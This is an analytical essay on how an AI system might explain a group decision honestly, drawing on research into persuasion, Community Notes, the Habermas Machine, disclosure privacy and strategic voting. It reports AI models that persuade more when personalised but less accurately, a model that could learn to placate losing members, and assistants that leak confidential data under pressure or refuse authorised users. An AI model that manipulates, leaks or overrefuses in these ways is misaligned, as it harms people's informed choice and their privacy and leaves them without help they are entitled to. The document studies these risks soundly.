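If honest private messages are believable to both audiences, an honest public one must be too, because a speaker who gains nothing by lying to either audience alone gains nothing by lying to both at once. But this depends on there being only two states. In the master's thesis *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) extended the model to three types of speaker and found cases where private messages carry information but no public message is credible. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found some support for the theory. Senders passed on more information in the games where the theory allows an honest message to be believable, and adding a second audience changed what they communicated.

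Mutual discipline makes an honest announcement believable, but it does not make the company announce anything. If both factions would stay without an announcement, the company would earn 4 by keeping quiet and only 3 by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who keeps both candidates for a promotion by never saying which one will get it. A co-op that wants to benefit from public explanations should therefore require them in advance.

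### Recasting an argument for the listener

Explanations can also differ in their moral language. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested political arguments rewritten to appeal to the other side's values. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people overcome inequality. When asked to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten participants appealed to its values.

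A language model can easily adapt an argument to each listener. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants would move toward its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

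In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the arguments moved opinions by less than one extra point on a 100-point scale. Training the models to persuade, or telling them to fill their answers with information, had larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

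Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models tailor arguments. They also measured changes of opinion among strangers, whereas members of a co-op can compare messages afterwards. An argument that persuaded member 4 in private might cause lasting resentment if member 4 learned that member 1 had received a different one.

For member 4, a recast explanation might read, "Your faith teaches people to keep their word, and you agreed to add up the ratings." Rawls permits arguing from beliefs one does not hold, which he calls conjecture. He requires it to be "sincere and not manipulative", and says that speakers must openly explain their intentions and state that they do not assert the premises themselves. The system's message does neither. It also raises the question of how software knows what member 4's faith teaches. The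 legal scholar Schwartzman defends reasoning from conjecture against such doubts about the speaker's authority, and against charges of insincerity and cultural imperialism.

An honest version would give the real reason first and present the rest as conjecture: "The system chose the workshop because it had the highest total. It did not consider anyone's religion. If your faith values keeping agreements, that may be a reason for you to accept the result." This is clumsier and probably less persuasive, but Member 4 can accept or reject the conjecture without mistaking it for the reason behind the decision.

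### Keeping different accounts honest

Tailored explanations of one decision can stay honest if they meet four conditions:

1. **Truth.** Every statement in every version is true.
2. **One record.** All the versions draw on the same ratings, rule and result.
3. **Consistency.** All the versions give the same reason for the decision, and a member who read them all would find no contradiction.
4. **Openness.** Every member can read every version.

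Suppose the system begins its explanation to every member with "The system added up everyone's ratings, and the workshop won with 30 points." For members 1, 2 and 3, it adds, "Two members rated it 2, so you may want to ask them what would make it easier to live with." For members 4 and 5, it adds, "The reading room, which you rated higher than the workshop, came second with 27." These accounts meet the first three conditions. They begin with the same reason, and each adds something useful to its readers. If the system also lets all five members read both, they meet the fourth.

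Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 read, "The workshop won because most of you liked it best", while members 4 and 5 read, "The workshop won because it had the highest total." Both facts are true, but the system only added up the ratings, so the first explanation gives a false reason. Anyone who saw both explanations would also wonder whether the system had a fixed rule.

Some pairs of explanations are harder to judge. The system could tell the winners that the workshop was "the clear favourite, with ratings of 9, 9 and 8", and tell the others that it "won by only 3 points out of 30". Both statements come from the record, and neither is strictly false. But the winners would think the matter settled, while members 4 and 5 would think they had nearly won. The first three conditions do not clearly rule this out, because each version misleads by what it omits. Openness helps more, because five people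 who can compare the two texts will soon notice the difference, and a company that expects this is less likely to send such a pair.

Openness also makes private messages nearly public. This provides mutual discipline, because the company can no longer tell each faction that the rule favours it. But it can also cause subversion. If the quiet faction can read the advice to the workshop faction about machinery, the company may no longer be willing to admit that the result was close. Openness is probably still worthwhile in the co-op, where members are likely to forward messages to each other anyway.

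The system could post one account of the rule and the result for everyone, with a short note under it for each member or subgroup, much as the Turin guide displayed its reasons together. If members have already seen each other's ratings, everyone can see every note. If they rated in private, as in the co-op, even the note to members 4 and 5 reveals that both preferred the reading room to the workshop. The system would have to leave out that preference, or put it in a note about the reader's own ratings that only the reader can see.

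## Finding wording that opposing sides accept

If the co-op posts one account of the decision for all five members, it needs wording that both the workshop faction and the quiet faction will accept, though each may prefer a version that favours its own side. Researchers have worked on this problem for two similar tasks: correcting misleading posts on social media and stating what a divided group thinks. In the first, an algorithm selects among texts that people or AI systems have proposed. In the second, an AI system also writes the texts.

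### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, which launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch, when the site was called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to all users only if its score is high enough.

Counting votes is a poor way to score notes, because a large political camp can vote through a misleading note that suits it. An early version required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, but a well-organised group could still reach that. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its replacement, a "bridging" algorithm that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that person u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

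r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ** is the overall mean, a baseline for how readily people rate notes helpful.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's intercept, which is higher for generous raters.
- **iₙ** is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that the other terms do not explain. This is the note's score.
- **fᵤ × fₙ** is the rater's factor times the note's factor. It is positive if the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative if it does not.

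The algorithm finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. The factors emerge from who tends to agree with whom, without using labels for who belongs to which camp. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X, negative factors are associated with left-leaning raters and positive factors with right-leaning raters.

If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the factors can explain the ratings and the note's intercept can stay low. The factors cannot explain approval from both camps, because the product of the rater's and the note's factors raises the predicted rating for one camp and lowers it for the other. The algorithm also penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before raising the note's intercept. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues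 published, X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40.

Suppose 16 left-leaning people, each with a factor of −1, and 4 right-leaning people, each with a factor of 1, rate two notes. All 20 are equally generous, so their intercepts are 0, and the baseline is 0.2. Without the penalties, which would lower the scores somewhat, the model gives these results:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | All raters | Note factor | Note intercept | Displayed? |
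|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.30 | No |
| Moderate | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.55 | Yes |

The one-sided note would win a simple vote. The model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from the right. These predictions match the ratings exactly, and the note scores only 0.30. In this simplified case, a note's score is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus the baseline, so the 4 right-leaning raters together count as much as the 16 on the left. A note can still appear without approval from all 4. If one of them had liked the one-sided note, it would have scored 0.425 and appeared.

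After a first round of scoring, the algorithm also drops raters whose early ratings matched the results less than 66% of the time or who wrote too many poor notes, and then scores everything again. In 2022 these filters removed about half of the raters. They protect against careless or malicious voting, but thoughtful people who often disagree with the outcome also lose influence.

### Effects, delays and notes written by AI

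Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In the first, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, and people who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. In a second survey, which included some notes that had scored too low for display, people who saw the bridging algorithm's notes were 26% less likely to agree. On Twitter itself, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it.

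*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, cites two later studies that also found large effects. In one, reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, and in the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. A third study it cites examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate.

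Most notes never appear. Even leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, Miller and colleagues report that only 10.4% of human-written notes earn a "helpful" status, while 9.0% are rated "not helpful" and about 80% remain undecided. The notes that do appear are often late. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission by the research organisation ISD to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives a median delay of more than 15 hours after the misleading post, although most people see a post in its first hours. ISD also suspects that showing more notes on controversial subjects would reduce trust in the programme, which would mean the method works least well on the subjects that divide people most.

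People also try to manipulate the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 followers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful. After about a day, the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, but reporters found at least twenty other cases of this channel or another one making such requests.

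Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones X shows. Li and Bakker ran such a system for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, against 18% of the human ones. The AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so it usually wrote later and its notes collected fewer ratings. The penalties keep a note's score low when it has few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18).

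Critical raters, however, were more likely to mark the AI notes as unnecessary (37% versus 26%), often because the system corrected a joke or opinion as if it were a factual claim. An AI explaining a decision could make a similar mistake by answering member 4's objection with arithmetic.

In June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's own team wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned "helpful" status, though its notes received 22% of the ratings. It also proposed the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where another writer proposed one too. Miller and colleagues report that helpful notes per day have grown by 86% since AI writers arrived. Human writers remain important, since 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

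The team trained one of the writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful, and the system deletes notes that are rated poorly early on, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also tunes more of the text for these raters' approval.

### Group statements written by a language model

A note corrects somebody else's post. A group statement expresses what the members themselves think, so they have to recognise their own views in it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, present a system from Google DeepMind that writes such statements. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. A group of about five people uses it as follows:

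1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-identical candidates do not split the vote. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning statements.
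5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement.
7. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those. They finally choose between the best original and the best revision.

The system uses rankings because they don't require it to compare how strongly people feel. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that an earlier version did make this comparison, which may encourage members to exaggerate, as adding up ratings can.

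The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one participant acted as the mediator and wrote a statement after some training, with a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the AI received criticisms in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced mediator in a full discussion.

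Criticism improved the statements. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time. People might simply prefer whatever they read last, so Tessler and colleagues also had participants rank revisions that used the criticisms against revisions that ignored them. Those that used the criticisms ranked higher.

The process also brought opinions closer together. If 80% of a group agree with a proposal and 20% disagree, its agreement score is 60. This score rose by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

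Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions, and found a similar rise in agreement. This supports the result, but the same team ran both tests, and all the participants lived in one country.

### What agreement can hide

People on both sides can agree on something false. The Habermas Machine cannot check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. They argue that other democratic processes have the same weakness, and that a real assembly would also hear from experts. Community Notes has some protection because volunteers can look for sources and mark notes that lack them, but its algorithm still measures approval and can reject a true note because one camp dislikes it.

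An AI decision has an advantage here because the system can keep a record of what it did. The co-op can reject any explanation that contradicts the record before asking members what they think. The explanation "Most of you liked the workshop best" would fail this test, even if members liked that explanation.

Bridging can also select vague wording. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that methods based only on agreement may have "a natural bias towards anodyne statements". In the co-op, suppose all three members of the workshop faction and one of the two in the quiet faction approve of the sentence "We weighed everyone's wishes and chose a use that will serve the co-op." Two members of the workshop faction and one of the quiet faction approve of a sentence that gives the rule and the totals. The average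 of the two factions' approval rates is 75% for the vague sentence and 58% for the informative one, so bridging would select the vague sentence, which doesn't explain the decision.

The evidence from the Habermas Machine is more encouraging, because outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. But a statement can inform readers about a group's opinions and still be too vague to act on. The peacebuilding study suggests scoring how concrete a statement is as well as how much agreement it attracts, and asking people to vote on the final text. A simpler safeguard for the co-op would be to require every candidate explanation to name the rule and the result.

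A statement can also represent a minority's position while losing its reason. "Some members would have preferred a quieter use" puts member 4 on the correct side of the dispute but presents a religious duty as a preference for quiet. Tessler and colleagues address the general worry about minorities by measuring how much weight their opinions had in the statements. People in the minority made up 29% of the group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But this measures how far a statement leans towards "agree" or "disagree", not whether it keeps the minority's reasons. The outside judges found no clear difference between the AI and the human mediators in whether they included the minority's view.

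*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gives more direct evidence about reasons. It tested 18 language models' summaries of what 1,000 people thought about tariffs and, separately, about how AI changes life. On tariffs, some people took a common position for an unusual reason, such as a supporter who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these opinions about 0.03 less well than the others on a scale from 0 to 1. For randomly chosen opinions, the difference was at most 0.002. The gap is small, the scores came from an automated judge that agreed only moderately with people, and newer models may do better. But even a small average gap could hide a few cases in which the summary left out the reason completely.

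Designers could give minorities more weight by choosing a different voting rule, as Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. They could also publish several statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes research on choosing a set of statements that represents people's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If member 4 agrees, the co-op could add member 4's reason to the common account in member 4's own words. The members then wouldn't all have to endorse the wording on that point.

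Another objection is that agreement may be the wrong aim. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that people deliberate well if they come to share an understanding of how their reasons lead to their preferences, even if they still disagree. In his proposed test, each person rates the reasons and ranks the options. The test then checks whether each pair of people differs about the options to the same degree as about the reasons. Members 1 and 4 could score well on this test while still wanting different rooms.

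People may rank a statement highly because they reasoned their way to common ground or only because the AI found wording they could all tolerate, and the rankings cannot show which. Flechtner therefore calls the Habermas Machine's result underdetermined, though not wrong. His experiments do not settle the question, because they studied language models deliberating with each other. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That would be a good outcome for the co-op, but a high endorsement score could also reflect polite resignation.

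### Using these methods to explain an AI decision

The most useful idea to borrow from the Habermas Machine experiments is to ask both sides about the wording separately from the decision. Participants rated how well a statement argued its case, whether or not they agreed with it. Member 4 could likewise say whether an explanation is clear and fair without approving of the workshop. The experiments' criticism round would also work well here. If member 4 wrote, "This makes my objection sound like a hobby," the system could revise the text and check it against the record again.

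The Community Notes algorithm would not work for the co-op. It needs raters with at least ten past ratings, and a note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it. With only five members and no history, it could not estimate who usually disagrees with whom. It also uses a single factor to represent differences in viewpoint, which would be too crude here because members 4 and 5 both dislike the workshop but for different reasons. The algorithm would suit a platform that has to explain one moderation rule to millions of people and has plenty of past ratings. The Habermas Machine was designed for groups of about the co-op's size.

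Both methods carry a new risk when they are used to explain a decision. Participants in the experiments discussed public policy and no decision followed, whereas members 4 and 5 have lost a room. A model trained to predict which statements people will endorse might learn which explanations make the losers stop objecting. Even if every candidate explanation were true, the model could favour the one that draws the least attention to the choice of rule.

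Some members may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated discussion, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If member 4 declines to write an opinion, the system cannot include member 4's reason, and the others may mistake the resulting text for a consensus.

None of these experiments asked people to judge an explanation of an AI decision that had gone against them. They don't show whether wording that both sides approve would help the losing side understand the decision, or whether that approval would last once the workshop opened. To find out, researchers could give groups a decision with real consequences and compare the wording that gets the most approval across camps with a plain statement of the rule and totals. They would need to ask the losing members what the system did and why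 they objected, and ask the winners to describe that objection.

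## Deciding how much to reveal about individual members

Wording that both factions accept can still reveal too much about their members to each other. If the explanation of the workshop includes ratings, the other members may learn who gave the 2s. The ratings also make it easier to manipulate the result, because members can see which false rating would change it. But members who see each other's ratings may also notice a false one. The co-op has to weigh these effects when choosing among roughly five levels of disclosure, each adding to the one before.

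| Level | What the co-op reads | What members can work out about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | "The room will be a workshop." | Very little, unless most members think alike |
| Rule | "It had the highest total rating." | Several members probably rated it well |
| Totals | "Workshop 30, reading room 27, playroom 26, prayer room 19." | Members who pool their own ratings can narrow down the rest |
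| Anonymous ratings | "The workshop received 9, 9, 8, 2 and 2", and so on for each use | Somebody rated the prayer room 10, and probably who |
| Named ratings | All twenty ratings with names | Everything |

### What each level gives away

Even without an explanation, a group's decision reveals something about its members' preferences. *DeepGroup* (2021) describes a program that can infer those preferences from the decision. Its inferences were more accurate when the members had similar preferences, since the decision then represents each of them well. The co-op's members disagree, so the decision alone reveals little about any one of them.

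Telling the group that the ratings were added together reveals little about any one member, but under some other rules the winning score is one person's rating. "The prayer room won with a 10" reveals member 4's rating, and "nobody rated the reading room below 4" reveals member 2's, even though neither sentence names anyone.

Totals hide individual ratings better in larger groups. If only two people rate, each can subtract their own rating from the total and learn the other's. In the co-op, members 1, 2 and 3 could pool their ratings. They gave the workshop 26 of its 30 points, so the other two gave it 4 between them, and neither can have rated it above 3. They gave the prayer room 6 of its 19 points, so the other two gave it 13 between them, and at least one of them rated it 7 or higher.

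Removing names protects people whose ratings are ordinary, but an unusual rating can still identify someone. The prayer room's ratings were 10, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and anyone who knows that member 4 prays can guess who gave the 10. The system should at least list the ratings for each use separately, from highest to lowest. If it keeps each person's four ratings together in one row, whoever recognises the 10 also learns that member 4 gave the playroom a 1. An explanation of how the result would have changed without one member can expose that person even if it includes no ratings.

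Unusual people face a similar risk from explanations of ordinary machine-learning models. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) studied explanations that show the training records that most influenced a prediction. In an income data set, when each explanation showed one record, the likelihood of disclosure was 10% overall but 21% for people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, who made up 3% of the data. Not every minority group was at higher risk, since the figure for Black people, who made up 10% of the data, was 9%.

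### What people are willing to let a group see

Najafian and colleagues have studied what people would let a group explanation disclose about them. *Someone really wanted that song but it was not me!* (Najafian, Inel and Tintarev, 2020) describes a study in which 200 people saw an explanation of why a system had chosen a song for them and two acquaintances. The explanation named nobody at first. Participants could switch on names, ratings (only as "high" or "not high") and a remark about who had a strong personality. The table shows how many left each detail hidden.

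| Situation | Hid names | Hid ratings | Hid personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three got the song they wanted | 32% | 26% | 44% |
| The participant did not | 46% | 30% | 48% |
| The two acquaintances did not | 51% | 37% | 47% |

People hid more when the group disagreed, whether or not they got their way. They hid names more often than ratings in all three situations, which suggests that many would accept anonymous ratings. But the ratings were of songs, in two broad categories.

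For *Factors Influencing Privacy Concern for Explanations of Group Recommendation* (2021), Najafian, Delic and colleagues recruited 114 people in 38 real groups of three. Half were close groups of equals, such as friends, and half were looser groups of unequal rank, such as staff with their manager. All the participants read an explanation of why an app had recommended an Amsterdam cannabis café to their group. They read that Carol would love the café, was feeling sad and wouldn't be talked out of it, and that Bob and John were at a gay bar nearby. The explanation also included everyone's age. One person in each group played Carol, whose tastes differed from the others'.

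Being in Carol's position raised people's privacy concern about as much as belonging to a close group lowered it (model coefficients of 0.97 and −0.90). In written comments, 34% of the minority objected to disclosing emotions, compared with about 10% of the majority. In looser groups, 28% objected to disclosing sexual orientation, compared with 5% in close ones.

The minority result is weaker because the text revealed more about Carol than about the others, which alone could have worried the people in her place. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because people in Carol's position were also more likely to object to the text placing Bob and John at the gay bar (31% against 10%). Carol also got the café she wanted, so the study doesn't show how someone like member 4, who is in the minority and lost, would feel.

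People behave differently when they choose what to share and need to win an argument. In *Exploring User Concerns about Disclosing Location and Emotion Information in Group Recommendations* (Najafian, Draws and colleagues, 2021), participants used a chatbot to persuade two imagined companions, whom they did not know well, to visit or skip a place. To support their case, they could share their location and their feelings, and they chose whether to give each exactly, approximately or not at all. 5% withheld their location, while 33% withheld their feelings. For each kind of information, 40% chose the approximate version. Being in the minority had no reliable effect.

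The researchers suspected that the pressure to persuade had hidden the effect, so they added participants whose imagined companions agreed at once, bringing the total to 541. People who had to persuade revealed more about their feelings, but the minority still did not differ from the majority. One participant explained that the others "were argumentative and kept pushing". A system that lets members argue after a decision could put member 4 under the same pressure to explain why prayer matters to them.

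Najafian, Musick and colleagues (2023), in *How do people make decisions in disclosing personal information*, offered 278 people seven personal reasons to use in a discussion about a restaurant. Each imagined a group with a peer and a superior. Some had the competitive task of persuading the others to accept or skip the place, and the rest had the cooperative task of reaching a decision together. The share who disclosed each kind of information was:

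| Location | Finances | Health | Alcohol | Emotion | Sexuality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62% | 42% | 28% | 23% | 10% | 9% |

People who saw more risk in disclosing things disclosed less. This effect was stronger in the competitive task, though the difference between the tasks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Some participants in the cooperative task said that sharing would help the group decide, so they may have minded the risk less. Being in the minority had no direct effect on how risky or useful disclosure seemed, but it raised people's general concern about privacy, and people with more of this concern trusted the group less.

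In the 2021 and 2023 chatbot studies, people chose what to reveal, using invented personal details and imagined companions. The café study used real groups but an invented story, and the system disclosed the information. A system that announces the co-op's decision is closer to the café study, so the strong minority effect found there is probably the safer guide. Religion was the reason people shared least, and it is the one that would explain member 4's ratings.

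People worry much less in some settings. In *More Than the Sum of Its Members* (2004), Jameson reports that over 90% of surveyed users of the film recommender PolyLens had no privacy concerns about showing their predicted ratings to their group. These findings suggest showing named ratings to friends choosing a film, but at most totals to colleagues or in disputes over religion. The level of disclosure can also vary from one detail to another. The approximate options were popular in the chatbot study, and *CIDER* (2026), a data set on privacy preferences, contains judgments of nine ways to share the same information.

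### Whether an AI assistant keeps a secret

Choosing a level of disclosure only helps if the system sticks to it. A member who reads "the workshop received 30 points" can repeatedly ask the assistant who rated it 2. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), introduces Muses-Bench, a set of tests for assistants that serve several people at once. One test measures how well a model protects information that only some users may see.

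The model guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people allowed to see it. Another language model plays the users, both authorised and unauthorised, who talk to it for up to ten rounds. In some versions, the unauthorised users falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or pretend to be someone else. The privacy score measures how well the model withholds the information from unauthorised users, and the usefulness score measures how well it serves authorised ones, both out of 100. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, and the table shows some of the newest.

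| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 97.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked private information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. A similar assistant in the co-op might refuse to tell member 4 their own ratings. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so avoiding leaks doesn't have to make an assistant less helpful.

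Privacy scores generally fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and by the end it had leaked something in 36% of conversations. GPT-5.2 scored 100 throughout. A developer who tests an assistant with one question could therefore badly overestimate how well it protects private information.

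Yang and colleagues also reran the test with four older models, each talking to a single user. GPT-5.2 had leaked nothing in the group, but it leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an unauthorised user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected privacy better alone, scoring 89.6 compared with 78.3 in the group. The co-op would have to test its assistant in both the shared channel and private messages, since good behaviour in one doesn't guarantee it in the other.

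The benchmark uses invented people and an explicit list of who may see what. It doesn't test whether a model gives ratings away indirectly, for instance by answering "Would the reading room have won without member 1?" Newer models may also do better. But the co-op doesn't have to rely on the model to keep ratings private. Ordinary software can hold the ratings, add them up and pass only the totals to the model that writes the explanation, so that model never receives an individual rating it could leak. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend checks outside the model over instructions in its prompt.

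### How disclosed facts help members to rate strategically

A careful designer might look for a rule under which lying never helps, so that it wouldn't matter what members knew. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is impossible under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem concerns a finite group and a rule that meets these conditions:

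- It accepts any rankings of the options that the members might submit.
- It always picks exactly one option, and chance plays no part.
- At least three different options can win, depending on the rankings.
- No member is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

Under any such rule, in at least one situation, a member can get an option they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't imply that every member can always do so, or that anyone will.

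Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use ratings, but Gibbard's theorem does, because it covers any kind of report. It shows that, for some preferences, no single report is best whatever the other members do. Disclosure matters because a member who knows what the others have submitted can choose the best report in response.

The co-op's ratings contain an example under each of two rules.

| | Member 4, additive rule | Member 1, least-misery rule |
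|---|---|---|
| Honest result | Workshop wins, 30 to 27 for the reading room | Reading room wins with a lowest rating of 4, against 2 for the workshop |
| False ratings | Workshop 1 instead of 2, reading room 10 instead of 7 | Reading room 1 instead of 5 |
| New result | Reading room wins, 30 to 29 | Workshop wins with 2, and the other uses score 1 |
| Facts needed | The rule and the totals | The rule and the winner |

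Member 4 needs both false ratings. Raising the reading room to 10 only produces a tie at 30, and lowering the workshop to 1 still leaves it ahead by 29 to 27. Rating the reading room as highly as the prayer room would be risky if the prayer room had a chance, because it might give victory to member 4's second choice. But the totals show that the prayer room is 11 points behind even with member 4's 10 counted, while the reading room is only 3 points behind. Member 4 can therefore plan both false ratings without seeing anyone else's ratings.

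Member 1, who prefers the workshop and the playroom to the reading room and has already rated the prayer room 1, needs even less information. Knowing only the rule and that the reading room is winning, member 1 can tell that rating it 1 will bring either an improvement or, at worst, a tie between all four uses. Seeing every use's lowest rating would only tell member 1 that the workshop, not the playroom, would replace the reading room.

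According to Jameson, an early version of MusicFX, which chose the music for a gym, removed any genre that someone present said they hated. Some users learned to change the channel at once by claiming to hate whatever was playing. They didn't need to know other people's ratings, because they could hear which genre had been chosen and knew that one strong dislike would remove it.

The other members can retaliate. If member 5 responded to member 1 by rating the workshop 1, every use would score 1 and they would all tie under the least-misery rule. If member 1 expected member 4's plan, member 1 could rate the workshop 10 and the reading room 1, and the workshop would win again by 30 to 26.

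### Rules that are harder to manipulate

Designers can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. If the co-op first narrowed the choice to the workshop and the reading room, a simple majority vote would give nobody a reason to lie, because only two options could win. The co-op could also draw one name at random and give that person their favourite, which would let all five members safely name their true first choice. But the prayer room and the playroom would each have a one-in-five chance of being chosen, and the explanation for the result would be that it was decided by a random draw.

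Another way is to decide something for which each person prefers amounts nearer to their ideal, and to take the median, the middle value when the answers are in order. Nobody can then bring the result closer to their own wish by exaggerating. Jameson's Travel Decision Forum, a prototype for planning a group holiday, included this method. It asked members to rate features such as a sauna on a scale from "don't want it" to "want it". Suppose the co-op's members want 1, 1, 2, 8 and 4 quiet hours a day in the workshop. The average is 3.2 hours and the median is 2. If member 4 asked for 24 hours instead of 8, the average would double to 6.4, but the median would remain 2.

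This rule is also easy to explain, which Jameson counts as an advantage. Almost anyone can understand how the median works and why lying doesn't help. But the rule ignores how strongly members feel. In one of Jameson's examples, the median proposal for a beauty farm took no account of one member's strong opposition. In the co-op, member 4's wish for 8 quiet hours has the same effect as a wish for 3 would.

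The co-op could also choose the use with the highest median rating. The workshop would win with 8, ahead of the playroom with 6, and members 4 and 5 couldn't change that even by working together. The theorem still applies, so with other sets of ratings someone could gain by misreporting theirs.

Computer programs can design rules that resist manipulation and also satisfy members as well as possible on average. Jameson tried this and found that, without extra restrictions, it sometimes produced bizarre proposals, such as a group preference stronger than any member's own. People also found these rules harder to understand and remember than the median. He thinks a group that wants an explanation may sometimes be better off with a familiar rule such as the average, even though members can manipulate it.

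### When openness deters strategic rating

Openness can also discourage strategic rating. Tran, Felfernig and colleagues (2019), in *User Interfaces for Counteracting Decision Manipulation in Group Recommender Systems*, designed screens that show, in varying detail, how members adapt their ratings. The most transparent screen discouraged people most from pushing their favourite options. Information about item ratings and the group's recommendations had the strongest effect.

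The focus on changes probably matters, because a 10 for the reading room proves nothing on its own. Member 4 might really love reading. But if the screen shows that member 4 raised the rating from 7 to 10 just after the totals appeared, the others can guess why. A screen that shows only the latest totals would give member 4 all the facts the plan requires, and the others would see no sign of it.

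Jameson's prototype shows the opposite danger, since members could see each other's answers while filling in their own. A member who doesn't care about a sauna but sees that two others want one may claim to be strongly against it to cancel out their wishes. In a study with 22 students, very few showed any inclination to do this or suspected their friends of it, but most said they would worry about manipulation in a group with less trust. Fourteen preferred to see another person's preferences before giving their own, and three preferred not to.

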